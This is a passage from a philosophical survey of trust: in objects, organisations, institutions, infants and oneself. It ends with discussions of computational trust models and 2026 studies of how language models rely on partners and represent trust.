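Trusting an object does not always seem to mean trusting its maker. Sanford Goldberg, whom Nguyen discusses, holds that people can expect things of designed objects because they hold the designers to account. This fits a new phone better than an old rope. A climber deciding whether to use the rope wants to know how people have treated it since it left the factory, and the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant to that. Goldberg's explanation also does not cover trust in the ground, which nobody designed.

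Even so, the reproach that Nguyen describes is weaker than a grievance. The climber can judge that the rope failed to do what a rope in that position should do, but Nguyen accepts that this isn't moral criticism. A partner who lets go of the climber owes an explanation and perhaps an apology, but a rope can't owe either. So trust in objects involves the same vulnerability, lowered guard and shock at failure as trust between persons, but the object has no motives and there is no one to answer for the failure.

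Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues, against the usual view, that people really do trust inanimate objects. Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, recount a case of Tallant's in which a trickster convinces a child that her blackboard regularly communicates with her. She comes to trust the blackboard and will feel betrayed if the trickster then makes it mislead her. Her trust and anger are real, although neither is justified.

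The case is convincing, but it gives little reason to think that people can trust ladders. The child believes there is a will behind the chalk, whereas a decorator on a ladder knows there isn't one. Someone who thinks that trust is reliance on goodwill can say that the child trusts the blackboard by mistake and that the decorator only relies on the ladder. A later definition, from *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022), might include the decorator. On this definition, one party trusts another to do something if and only if the first believes that the second ought to do it and relies on the second to do it. A sound ladder ought to hold an adult in the sense that this is what ladders are for. If that kind of "ought" is enough, trust in ladders is common and usually sensible. If the "ought" has to express a duty, the decorator's trust would be as confused as the child's, because ladders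 have no duties.

### Trust or habit

Suppose Kant's neighbours timed their day by his walk and never wondered whether he would appear. Nguyen's definition of trust as an unquestioning attitude implies that they trusted him to appear, though Baier used them as the standard example of people who merely relied on someone. Nguyen can accept this, since the definition is meant to describe a form of trust that exists alongside trust in agents, not to replace it. But the example suggests that the unquestioning attitude may be only habit.

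A disposition to turn aside questions should separate trust from mere habit. Suppose Ana and Ben cross the same bridge every day without thinking about it, and then a colleague mentions having heard it creak. Ana immediately begins to wonder whether the bridge is safe, so she had only a habit of crossing. Ben satisfied himself long ago that the bridge was sound, and he gives the creak no more thought. Ben trusts the bridge and Ana doesn't, although they behaved identically until the colleague spoke.

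Carla is a harder case for Nguyen's account. She never satisfied herself that the bridge was safe, but she has crossed it for so many years that no remark about creaking would make her reconsider. Nguyen allows that people can trust without reasons and without ever having raised the question, so Carla counts as trusting the bridge as much as Ben does. The account therefore distinguishes trust from habits that give way easily, but not from stubborn ones.

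The bookshelf causes a different problem. Its owner may never question that it will hold, and may resist if someone else raises the question. By the definition this is trust, yet Nguyen says that the shelf's collapse would not feel like betrayal. So either the definition is too wide or betrayal isn't the mark of this kind of trust. The natural repair is to add the condition Nguyen uses to explain betrayal, so that people trust a thing when they have stopped questioning it *and* have built it into how they act. This excludes the shelf but still includes the steering. It would also cover a traveller who has stopped opening the script's confirmation emails and lets its bookings go straight into a calendar. If the script then books the wrong month, the traveller may be more shaken than someone who had been checking, but any complaint still goes to whoever wrote the script.

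Coliva goes further than Nguyen. *Hinge trust* (2025) draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a basic stance that people take towards their senses, objects and surroundings as well as towards each other. This stance comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and it is not reliance with something added. The objection about habit matters less here, because nobody would expect such a stance to rest on having settled a question. But hinge trust is less useful for comparing parties, because the traveller would already have it in the floor, the keyboard and their own eyesight before they could ask whom to give the card to.

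### Members and procedures

A travel agency, unlike a rope, is made up of people. If it books the wrong month, the traveller may say that the agency let them down, even though a particular clerk typed the date and a particular manager decided that nobody needed to check it. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley asks whether we need the idea of a trustworthy group in such cases, or whether trust in the members and reliance on the group's procedures would be enough.

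She tentatively answers that reliability is all we need from groups. She puts the burden of proof on those who want a theory of groups to include group trustworthiness, and holds that leaving it out is not a flaw. She does not argue that groups can't be trustworthy, and her own commitment account seems to allow that a firm that signs contracts could be. She also reports that Baier, who had once counted firms and nations among the parties that people can trust, later thought that her own account could not easily cover organisations.

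Some groups are merely reliable. When a crowd at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average was more accurate than individual experts' estimates. Anyone could have relied on the average, but nobody had vouched for it. An official statement looks different. The spokesperson is responsible for doing the job properly, but not for the truth of what the organisation has decided to announce, so if anyone vouches for the statement, it seems to be the organisation. Hawley's alternative is to treat the statement like a reading from a complex machine. Those who design, operate and maintain the machine are each responsible for their part in keeping it accurate, but none of them asserts the reading.

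She treats resentment similarly. A householder can resent whoever painted graffiti on the front door without knowing who it was, but does not resent the wind for blowing litter into the garden. Likewise, the traveller can resent an unknown clerk. At a public relations firm whose purpose is to mislead, every employee may be doing the job well, but people can still blame those who founded the firm or keep it going. If no individual is at fault, people can be angry that they live in a society whose institutions work badly.

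Hawley adds that we need to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability in individuals because they are mostly free to be unreliable. A nearby headteacher let the children out at midday, and Hawley relied on their noise to remind her to have lunch, but the headteacher would not have wronged her by keeping them in. Public institutions lack this freedom, since we can require them to be reliable in the ways that matter to us. I think this argument supports the other side. If an institution owes the public reliability, its failures wrong people and give them a grievance against it, which was what distinguished trust from reliance. Hawley could reply that the obligation really falls on the officials, so it matters whether any obligations belong to a group rather than to its members.

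Some institutions evidently have obligations of their own. If the clerk and the manager have both left the agency by the time the traveller notices the mistake, neither they nor their replacements owe the traveller $400. The agency still does, because a contract can outlast everyone who arranged it. The traveller's complaint is then against the agency, even if the traveller also resents the clerk.

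### Groups that commit and answer for themselves

*Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023) accepts Hawley's burden of proof and tries to meet it. In *Demoralising Trust*, Bennett holds that people who trust expect a commitment to motivate the other party. On this view, a group can be trusted if it can make commitments, deliver on them and respond to reasons that others give it. A company that opens a factory takes on the legal limits for waste water and can understand them and act to meet them. A trade union can change its strategy after its members argue against it. Neither needs feelings or a group mind to do this.

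Bennett argues that confidence in a group can differ from confidence in its members. People may stay confident in an institution when its staff change, or may think well of everyone who works there but expect its bureaucracy to keep them from doing their jobs well. Hawley can explain both cases by saying that some procedures are reliable and others aren't. Bennett's example of a factory is harder for her to explain. Neighbours who suspect the factory of polluting the water could test the water themselves, study the evidence that the company submits to the regulator, or take the company's word. They depend on what the company chose to tell them only if they take its word. Hawley denies that groups choose their words freely, since internal mechanisms produce their statements. But a board that debates two versions of a statement and publishes the misleading one has made a choice through the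 company's own procedure for deciding what the company will say.

Bennett concedes more to Hawley about anger. After BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed 11 workers, many people were furious with the company. Some philosophers think that to blame someone is to demand that they feel the harm they have done, which a corporation can't do. Björnsson and Hess reply that corporations can have a functional equivalent of guilt. Bennett leaves the dispute open and argues that trust in a group doesn't depend on how it is settled, because trust depends on the group's commitments and its ability to act on them. The traveller's case suggests that even a grievance doesn't depend on how the dispute is settled. The agency can admit the error, refund the money and change its checks, and the traveller would have a complaint if it refused, whether or not the agency or anyone in it feels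 sorry.

Pouryousefi and Tallant bring survey evidence against Hawley. In 2008, Sapienza and Zingales asked 1,034 American households to rate their trust in different parties from 1 to 5. Banks scored 2.95, bankers 2.60 and people in general 3.33. Pouryousefi and Tallant argue that if trust in banks were simply trust in bankers, banks and bankers should score about the same. In a British survey, 1,066 people averaged 3.67 out of 5 on questions about their anger at the banks' behaviour in the financial crisis. The sociologist Olivia Nicol interviewed 33 bankers and found that they most often held "banks" responsible for the crisis.

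This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hawley's view allows for a gap between reported trust in banks and in bankers, because people may rely on a bank's procedures, or on the government's guarantee of deposits, while thinking little of the people who work there. The American survey treated trust as the expectation of beneficial or at least harmless behaviour, which doesn't distinguish trust from reliance. Anger is better evidence of trust, but Hawley already accepts that people direct such feelings at groups, and argues that they could more appropriately direct them at individuals. Pouryousefi and Tallant acknowledge that respondents may have been confused about collective agency, and that bankers might be expected to blame banks. The surveys do show that anyone who gives up the idea of trust in groups must hold that many people are mistaken about their own attitudes.

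*From Trust to Corporate Agency*, by Tallant and Pouryousefi, argues in the other direction, from trust to the nature of groups. Theories of trust generally require the trusted party to be a moral agent, and people speak, act and theorise as if they trust corporations, so we should accept that corporations are moral agents. But people also talk as if they trust ladders, and Tallant thinks they really do. Nobody would conclude from this that ladders are moral agents. The argument needs something that corporations have and ladders lack, and the obvious candidate is the ability to take on obligations and reason about them. Clark (2024) argues directly that organisations have this ability, though the need to produce an economic surplus makes it hard for businesses to be trustworthy.

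Trusting an organised group can therefore resemble trusting a person in some ways, because the group can make commitments, respond to reasons and answer for its failures. This trust doesn't involve affection, and it involves goodwill only if a policy of looking after customers counts as goodwill. The crowd at the fair can't be trusted in this way because it can't make decisions or commitments.

### Officials, rules and checks

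In courts and central banks, roles matter more than the people who fill them. Litigants seldom know the judge, and few savers could name the people who set interest rates. So if they trust the court or the central bank, it isn't obvious what they are trusting.

Trust in an institution such as a court is hard to explain by its officials, its rules or its checks alone. A judge who takes a bribe breaks an undertaking, and the losing side can resent that judge personally. But a litigant's confidence usually survives the news that a different judge will hear the case, so it can't depend much on who the judge is. Rules do nothing until someone applies them, and people can admire a judge while deploring the statute that the judge must apply. Checks such as appeals, audits and published reasons also need people to run them, and because nobody supervises the last person to check, the public has to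 depend on that person's discretion.

On Bennett's account, people who trust an institution are confident that it is committed to its function, can carry it out and will respond when someone points out a failure. An institution works through its officials, rules and checks, and one can make up for another. For example, if a bribed judge convicts an innocent person and an appeal court overturns the verdict, the court system has done what it undertook to do, even though the judge was untrustworthy and the rule against bribery didn't prevent the bribe. Some surveys pick up this attitude. A long-running American index of trust in government includes a question about whether the government wastes tax money, which concerns competence, and another about whether it is run by a few big interests for themselves or for everyone's benefit, which Bennett takes to concern what the government is committed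 to.

Appeals and audits exist because the people who design institutions expect some officials to err or cheat. Such suspicion would damage a friendship, but a litigant has more reason to trust a court that allows appeals than one that doesn't. One reason is that other people are paid to question the judge, so the litigant can adopt something like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. The checks also apply to every judge, so, like the routine audits by the traveller's employer, they imply no particular suspicion of this one.

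Checks can also take the place of trust. Bennett describes a political party that carries out its manifesto only because it fears a public backlash. Voters can rely on the party, but they can't be confident that it stands for what it is doing. Good results may also mislead people. If a central bank hits its inflation target only because oil prices fell, savers learn little about whether it would have acted to keep prices stable. Some checks damage what they are meant to protect. Bennett cites Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency can encourage dishonesty, and Nguyen's that they can discourage valuable work that is hard to justify to the public. So checks support trust best when the institution treats them as part of its own commitment. A central bank that publishes its forecasting errors unprompted, and changes its methods when outside economists find a fault, gives savers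 evidence of its commitment that they would not get if a court had ordered it to.

Trust in institutions, like trust in people, involves commitment, dependence on someone's discretion, the possibility of complaint and a general kind of responsiveness. Pouryousefi and Tallant quote Faulkner's view that people can trust a government to make decisions that take account of their needs and dependencies. But trust in institutions cannot include responsiveness to one particular truster. Jones's trustworthy friend is moved by the fact that you are counting on them, but a judge moved in this way by one party to a case would give everyone else a reason to distrust the court.

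## What changes when the truster is a child, a group or a program?

We can test whether trust depends on the truster by keeping the trusted party fixed and changing who does the trusting. Most accounts describe a truster like the traveller, an adult who can accept being vulnerable to someone, expect something of them, withhold trust from them, and feel betrayed if they fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, a truster must be able to be "vulnerable to betrayal in particular". Infants, companies and computer programs each seem to lack at least one of these abilities. If any of them can trust anyway, trust does not require the ability it lacks.

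### Trust before choice

Baier held that infants trust, even though they depend on adults for everything and have no choice about it. A newborn that accepts milk and lets an adult come close shows some trust. One that refused the breast as if it feared poison would show distrust, though few such babies would survive. She also argued that trust is easier to maintain than to start, so it would be hard to explain how any arose if everyone began with none. If infants have some confidence from birth in whoever supports them, we need only explain how people later lose it, limit it or transfer it to others.

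Baier concluded that a theory of trust should not require concepts or abilities that an infant can't have, which rules out requiring acts of will. Adults can seldom trust at will either. Someone who hears "Trust me!" either trusts the speaker already or needs a reason to. Baier considered promises an exception because they let people decide to accept an invitation to trust. In her reply to Lagerspetz, she described accepting vulnerability as including a near-welcoming attitude to one's situation, in contrast to anxiety or resentment. A baby that settles in its mother's arms seems to have something like this attitude. In *The Roots of Trust*, Mújdricza finds no decisive argument in the old debate over whether people learn basic trust or are born with it, but either way infants would trust long before they could choose to.

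It is harder to see how an infant could expect something of someone. Faulkner argues that infants trust their mothers but can't tell actions apart well enough to trust their mothers *to feed them*, so "A trusts B" must be more basic than "A trusts B to do X". *Do infants trust you?* (2024), a post on a philosophy blog, replies that infants only behave as if they trust. The post treats the ability to experience and reflect on the moral side of trust as part of trusting, and infants who can't form beliefs about what their mothers will do can hardly believe that their mothers have wronged them.

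Parents who neglect a baby wrong it whether or not it understands, and they would wrong it just as much if it had never trusted them, so the wrong doesn't show that it trusted them. The baby's reactions are better evidence. If a baby becomes wary of one adult, but not of others, after rough handling, then it had an attitude to that adult that has changed. Nguyen and Coliva, who don't require the truster to have any view of the other party's motives or duties, could call that earlier attitude trust, but Hawley could not, because a baby has no beliefs about anyone's commitments. So an infant either trusts in a simpler sense than the traveller does or doesn't trust at all.

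### Groups that trust

Suppose the traveller's employer has used one travel agency for ten years and lets its staff book there without a second quote. The company has money at stake and expects the agency to honour a contract. Its board can vote to end the arrangement at the next meeting, so the company can withhold trust more deliberately than most people can. If the agency overcharges, the company can't feel betrayed, but it can demand an explanation, claim the money back and take its business elsewhere. A very calm person might do the same without feeling much, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never trusted the agency.

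Hawley's doubts about trustworthy groups suggest a parallel doubt about groups as trusters. Perhaps only the managers trust the agency, and the company just follows procedures. This fits some companies, but a new manager who has never heard of the agency can book through it because of the board's decision, even if everyone who made that decision has left. The company's position can also differ from what its members think. Suppose every manager privately doubts the agency but assumes the others are satisfied. The company arguably still trusts the agency if the board once examined the agency's record and decided to waive second quotes, but it is only following a habit if nobody ever checked.

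Groups can also trust their own judgement. Jones's (2021) *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust* discusses Nadja El Kassar's argument that this kind of trust helps people whose word others routinely dismiss. In such a group, they feel they are respected members of a community of inquiry, which sustains their confidence in their own thinking. The group can also develop new concepts for resisting unjust practices. For example, a woman who suspects she is oversensitive about her boss's behaviour may stop doubting herself when colleagues describe the same behaviour, and together they may find a name for it.

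### Trusting oneself

When people trust their own memory or judgement, they are both truster and trusted. *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust* (Tanesini, 2019) describes intellectual self-trust as a set of dispositions to rely on one's cognitive faculties, together with positive feelings about them and confidence in one's willpower. She distinguishes a beneficial form, confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile forms.

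People can withhold trust from themselves, for example by writing down dates that they expect to forget. Whether they can betray themselves depends on what they trusted. Someone who misremembers a departure date may be annoyed with their memory, but it makes no sense to blame it, whereas someone who resolved to check the date and then didn't bother can blame themselves. The truster is the same in both cases, but trusting one's memory is like trusting a rope, while trusting oneself to do something is more like trusting a friend. Self-trust therefore supports object-dependence more than subject-dependence.

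*A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) makes self-trust a condition of trusting anyone else. In the original model, A trusts B only if A holds B to an expectation, B is responsible for meeting it, A could be mistaken, and A has become disposed to trust B. The revision adds that the same conditions must hold with A in B's place. One argument is that people who couldn't trust their later selves to do what they now want couldn't understand trusting somebody else to do it. The paper cites Ulysses and the Sirens to show that people can expect things of their later selves. But Ulysses didn't trust himself to resist the song, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and trusted them to ignore his pleas.

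The paper's other argument is better. A student who wants to learn a rule of logic has to decide whether the teacher deserves trust, and can't reasonably accept that decision if their own judgement doesn't deserve trust. This shows that people need some confidence in their judgement of those they trust, but not that they need to trust themselves in general. Someone with a failing memory, for example, can still recognise a trustworthy friend.

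### A history of mistreatment

Most people rarely ask whether they ought to trust others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the question is particularly pressing for people who can't take others' trustworthiness for granted, including victims of abuse, immigrants and travellers.

A travel agency might get 99 bookings in 100 right for most customers, but only 80 in 100 for customers whose foreign names its clerks keep misspelling. With $60 to gain and $400 to lose, the break-even chance was about 87%, so most customers should hand over the card and the customers with foreign names should not. The two groups disagree about the agency because they have had different experiences of it, though they could have the same idea of what trusting it would involve. Higher stakes can also change whether someone should trust the agency. Someone who would lose $1,200, perhaps because missing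 the trip would also mean losing a week's work, would need a chance of success above 95%.

According to the encyclopedia, Meena Krishnamurthy derives an account of justified distrust from Martin Luther King's political writings. On this account, distrust is a confident belief that others will not act justly. They may fail to do so out of fear or ignorance, so King could distrust white moderates without expecting ill will from them. Such distrust can help political minorities resist tyranny. Jason D'Cruz points out that distrust also harms the people who are distrusted, and recommends that people doubt their own distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype. The two views are compatible. A person whom the police have often stopped without cause has evidence for distrusting them, while an officer who distrusts that person because of a stereotype does not. Advice to be more trusting could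 therefore be good for the officer but bad for the person.

Power also affects what people can do about their distrust. Baier complained that moral philosophers took agreements between equals as their model, though for much of history women, servants and slaves did not choose the people they depended on. A servant who can't leave may distrust an employer completely and still have to rely on them for food, so people can withhold trust without being free to stop relying on someone. *The Moral Weight of Trust* reports Baier's suggestion that Christianity mixed trust in power with obedience to it, which led people to associate calls to trust with giving up critical reflection.

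According to the encyclopedia, the trauma of rape can profoundly reduce a person's sense that the world is a safe place with caring people in it. A survivor might accept that a particular friend is trustworthy and still be unable to trust them. In that case, the survivor has lost the ability to form an attitude that other people can form on the same evidence.

### A program that keeps score

Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* models trust between programs that have no mental states, feelings or emotions. Each agent calculates what proportion of another agent's past actions towards a similar goal succeeded, and trusts that agent only if the proportion is above a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that delegating is better than doing the job alone, and the model sets it above the agents' average performance. Others may deal with an agent that has no record, but they won't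 trust it, just as Crusoe and Friday dealt with each other before they trusted each other. The record can come from dealings with anyone, so two agents can trust each other the first time they meet.

Suppose a buying agent needs a plane ticket and would manage to buy one without help 85% of the time. Three selling agents have each attempted 200 similar sales. Seller A completed 188 (94%), seller B 172 (86%) and seller C 168 (84%). The average is 88%, and the designer sets the threshold for trust at 90%, so the buyer trusts only A.

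For Taddeo, trust is not a second relation alongside buying, but a property of the buying that makes it cheaper for the buyer, who can let A do the work and doesn't supervise it. This is why trusting a seller to deliver doesn't mean trusting it to be a good lawyer or astronaut. The model measures the level of trust by what the buyer saves:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the share of its available resources that the buyer uses, from 0 to 1, and y runs from 1 (full trust) through 0 to −1 (full distrust). A buyer that uses 10% has a trust level of 0.8³, or 0.512, and one that uses 80% has −0.216, which counts as distrust. The modeller chooses the power to reflect the context, and it can be any odd number. With a fifth power, the buyer that uses 10% would have a level of 0.328, so these figures depend heavily on that choice.

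The model has some practical weaknesses. A seller with two successes in two attempts scores 100% and ranks above seller A, whose 188 successes in 200 are much better evidence. The model also measures trust by the lack of supervision, so a buyer that doesn't have the resources to supervise anyone would count as highly trusting, much like a shopper who has to keep using a shop where someone poisoned the food.

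A deeper objection is that the buyer is only estimating. As in Gambetta's account, nothing in the rating separates trust from mere reliance, and a program could rate a disk drive the same way. Taddeo accepts the related objection that trust involves more than rational choice, but replies that the model can cover people if it leaves open how they judge trustworthiness and what they gain by trusting. For example, two customers both delegate to a bank without supervising it. One chose the bank after reading reviews and seeing it pay bills on time, while the other picked any bank to avoid thinking about the choice.

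Giving up supervision adds something to an estimate and brings the model closer to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, but it doesn't give the buyer a grievance. If seller A now fails nine times in a row, its record falls to 188 in 209, just under 90%, and the buyer switches to another seller without blaming A. *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* tries to add what is missing by having artificial agents hold each other responsible for meeting expectations. However, calling the buyer's forecast a normative expectation doesn't make it one. The paper also argues that trust needs a substantial self, and leaves the question of how a program without one could trust to later work.

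### Language models and imperfect partners

Unlike Taddeo's agents, language models don't have to follow a fixed rule about whom to trust. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) describes several earlier studies of what influences their trust. Chengxing Xie and colleagues compared models with people in trust games, where one player typically hands over money and the other decides how much to return, and found biases related to the partner. Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover examined how competence, benevolence, integrity and demographics affect models' trust in humans. Competence is a good reason to trust someone with a task, but demographics usually aren't, so a model that gave them weight could repeat the stereotyping that worries D'Cruz. Xin Sun and colleagues found that both people and models trust the same text more when it is labeled as human-written rather than AI-written.

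Chu and Huang instead tested whether models rely on imperfect partners to the right extent. Their October 2026 benchmark has 324 simulated scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice and allocating tasks. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, for example whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work, help the partner or take over. The rules state how partners perform and what each action and failure costs. The researchers use these rules to calculate which action has the lowest expected total cost, and they count that action as correct.

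In one scenario, a partner may do a small job in domain X, a job in domain Y and then a large job in X. In each domain, the partner has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being weak. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. Failure on the last job costs 12, and a guaranteed backup costs 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability in X. If it does, the partner is equally likely to be good or weak in X.

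If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good in X rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the possible reset then lowers this to 72.5%. The partner's chance of completing the last job is therefore 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275, or 73.5%. Delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, its chance of completing the last one is 51%, the expected cost of delegating is 5.88, and the model should buy the backup. The result in Y should not affect this choice, because it provides no evidence about X.

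Taddeo's ratio would lead to the same choices here, but only because of the price of the backup. After one success, the partner's record in X is 100%. If the backup cost 3, delegating would be a mistake, but relying on the record would still lead to delegating because the record doesn't reflect the software change.

The seven models differed widely:

| Model | Correct decisions | All three decisions correct | Both choices correct in paired histories (of 36) | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Paid a little more at first to learn (of 15) |
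|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 31 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 29 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 30 | 21 | 0 |

For the paired histories, the researchers changed the evidence or the rules and asked for one decision in each version. Gemini and Sonnet changed their choice exactly when they should have, but sometimes chose the wrong action. In one pair, the best choice was to keep a partner on the default contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Both models chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure,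 but chose too much in both cases.

Models also paid to check partners when the check cost more than it was expected to save. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later expected costs by only 0.046, but every model except Sol bought it. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 had no expected benefit even before the fee. The opposite mistake was less common, but Haiku skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying.

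A truster can also learn about a partner by letting it do some work. In one scenario, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an expected cost of 1.837 for the first round, or follow one adviser at a slightly higher cost of 1.860. Following one adviser would show whether that adviser had been right, which reduced the expected cost of all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet took the option with the better long-term result in only one of 15 such scenarios. But when a paid audit provided the same information, it bought the audit in all seven of the scenarios that the researchers could match.

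Better estimates did not reliably fix these problems. In 24 scenarios, the researchers gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Deciding how far to rely on someone therefore takes more than estimation. In this test it also took planning, but it did not require a grievance.

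The scenarios are simpler than most real work, since the rules state all the odds and costs and there are only three decisions. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so the study doesn't show how much a model's choices vary between attempts. But Sol's results show that a language model can rely on partners almost exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

This is still a test of reliance. A model can form accurate expectations and can withhold reliance by buying a backup, but the costs in the scenarios are only numbers in a prompt, and the model loses nothing if a partner fails. If an AI agent chose a booking site for the traveller, the agent would judge the site but the traveller would be vulnerable to its failure, much as a parent chooses a babysitter and the child has to live with the choice.

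### A model's concept of trust

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) examined how a language model represents trust internally. They used GPT-J-6B, a small and fairly old model, because it is fully open to inspection. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, for 100 one-line stories in which Katherine trusts her colleague Alice and 100 that show the opposite. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them a direction that represents trust. They found directions for related concepts in the same way and compared them with trust on a scale from −1 to 1.

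The researchers then averaged these scores for the concepts in each of five human theories. The highest average, 0.73, was for Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory, which treats trust as a mental state based on beliefs about the other party's competence, willingness and predictability. Stephen Marsh's computational theory was second at 0.70, and a theory by Roger Mayer and colleagues was last at 0.45. Among the individual concepts, confidence scored 0.92 and competence 0.85, while benevolence scored −0.14 and risk −0.85.

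The low scores may not show that the model's concept of trust leaves out goodwill and accepted vulnerability. In the risk stories, Katherine takes a risk *to help* Alice, which is different from risking something by depending on her. The ranking is also fragile, since leaving out benevolence raises the average for a theory by McKnight and colleagues from 0.66 to 0.83, the highest of the five. And the study concerns how a model represents trust between two characters, which a model could do without trusting anyone itself.

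### Different reasons or a different state

Track records, stakes and social position give trusters different reasons to trust or distrust. Two customers can disagree about whether to trust an agency while meaning the same thing by trust, and the same may be true of people in different countries who disagree about AI. A model that buys tests it doesn't need is using its reasons badly, but this doesn't show that its attitude is a different kind from that of other trusters.

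Whether infants and programs trust at all depends on which of the four abilities trust requires. It doesn't require the ability to choose, since adults seldom trust at will, and the company's case suggests that it doesn't require feeling betrayed either. Having something at stake and having expectations about what the other party *ought* to do are more plausible requirements. A company meets both, while an infant has a great deal at stake but no idea of what anyone ought to do. A language model can explain what an agency's contract requires, but in the cases above it has nothing of its own to lose.

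Suppose that the traveller and a model see the same records, both put an agency's chance of success at 99%, and both rely on it. If the agency books the wrong month, the model can write a letter of complaint, but only the traveller has lost $400 and has a grievance. Both of them trusted the agency on a risk-assessment view, but only the traveller did on a view that requires the truster to have a possible grievance.

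## Is trust one relation or several?

When a program replaces the traveller, or a script replaces the friend, trust loses some of what it normally includes between two adults. What remains could be the same relation with a part missing, or a different relation. People who design programs that deal with humans and other programs need a working answer, because they have to specify what trusting involves before a program can do it. Many of the most direct answers come from these designers and from philosophers who work on their problems.

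### A general class and its subclasses

In object-oriented programming, a programmer can define a general class, such as "vehicle", and then define "car" and "bicycle" as subclasses. Each subclass inherits whatever the programmer wrote for vehicles, such as having a top speed, and adds features of its own, such as a fuel tank. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011), in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, describe trust in this way. Their general class, which they write as TRUST, covers people and artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that act autonomously and adapt to their surroundings. It has six principles:

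1. Trust is a relation between a truster and a trusted party, and either may be human or artificial.
2. The truster decides to delegate to the trusted party something that matters for reaching a goal.
3. Trust involves risk. The less the truster knows about the other party, the higher the risk and the more trust it takes.
4. The truster expects to gain.
5. The trusted party may or may not know that the truster trusts it.
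6. Good outcomes encourage the truster to go on trusting.

The truster and the trusted may each be human or artificial, and they may deal with each other in person or electronically, which makes eight subclasses of trust. A robot deals with someone in person if they talk in the same room, but not if they talk by telephone. The usual subject of philosophy is one of these subclasses, trust between two people who meet in person.

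The paper's example of people trusting programs is robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay out of parts of a site. Crawlers are programs that collect pages for search engines. They can ignore the request, but in 2007 researchers found the file on more than 38% of the sites they examined. Grodzinsky and colleagues take this as evidence that owners extended their trust from people they had met to the programmers of crawlers, and then to the crawlers themselves. However, when crawlers ignored the file, some owners tried to shame the people who had deployed them. This suggests the owners trusted those people and only relied on the crawlers.

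Defining a general class does not show that its members have much in common. A programmer could put library books and bank loans in one class because both have a borrower and a due date. The six principles would support the view that trust is one relation if they captured what makes an attitude trust. But Baier pointed out that her blackmailer does not trust the victim, and the blackmailer seems to satisfy all six. The blackmailer leaves it to the victim to fetch the money, runs a risk, expects to gain, and is more inclined to try again if the victim pays.

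The principles are also too strict in one respect. In one of the paper's examples, a three-year-old trusts her mother to feed her, but she has hardly *decided* to delegate the task. The model puts her in the same subclass as a 40-year-old who trusts an employer to pay wages, and describes the difference between them only as part of the context. If infants trust in a simpler sense than adults, as Baier's and Faulkner's arguments suggest, this difference matters more than whether two adults talk in person or by email.

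### Trusting someone who may be a program

In *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust* (2024), Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller revised the model because chatbots had undermined some of its assumptions. The original model assumed that each party could tell whether the other was human. But an employee of a multinational company had sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake. The revision therefore adds a party of unknown type, written "?", which creates four more subclasses, for a total of twelve. All four involve electronic contact, because robots could not yet pass for people in person.

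The revision also changes three of the principles. Under the old version, an artificial truster would hold explicit figures for risk and trust, but such figures are hard to find in a model that has learned from data. The expectation of gain may now come from the training data as well as the designer. A trusted human may also not know whether the truster is a person.

The largest change applies only when the trusted party is artificial. Wolf and colleagues add its developers and any data used to train it, because anyone who trusts the program also trusts these, often without realising it. They found nothing to add when the trusted party is human. This claim of object-dependence needs some defence, because people are shaped by others too. The traveller's friend learned geography from a teacher, yet nobody thinks that trusting the friend to book the right airport involves trusting the teacher.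 The best explanation is that the friend can answer for the booking and the program can't, so the traveller needs someone else who can. If so, "trusting the program" may be a combination of relying on the program and trusting its developers, rather than a subclass of trust with extra features.

The model does not address cases in which the truster does not know what the other party is. Suppose "Robin", in a travel agency's chat window, promises a traveller a refund. The traveller assumes that Robin is a clerk, but Robin is a program. The traveller's attitude more plausibly depends on what they take Robin to be than on what Robin really is, though what Robin really is determines whether the attitude fits. If the nature of trust depended on what Robin really is, the traveller would be mistaken about their own attitude, and replacing the program with a clerk could change that attitude without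 the traveller noticing anything. A traveller who is unsure what Robin is could still have a conditional attitude, and hold Robin to the promise if Robin turns out to be someone who can make one.

### Competence, willingness and persistence

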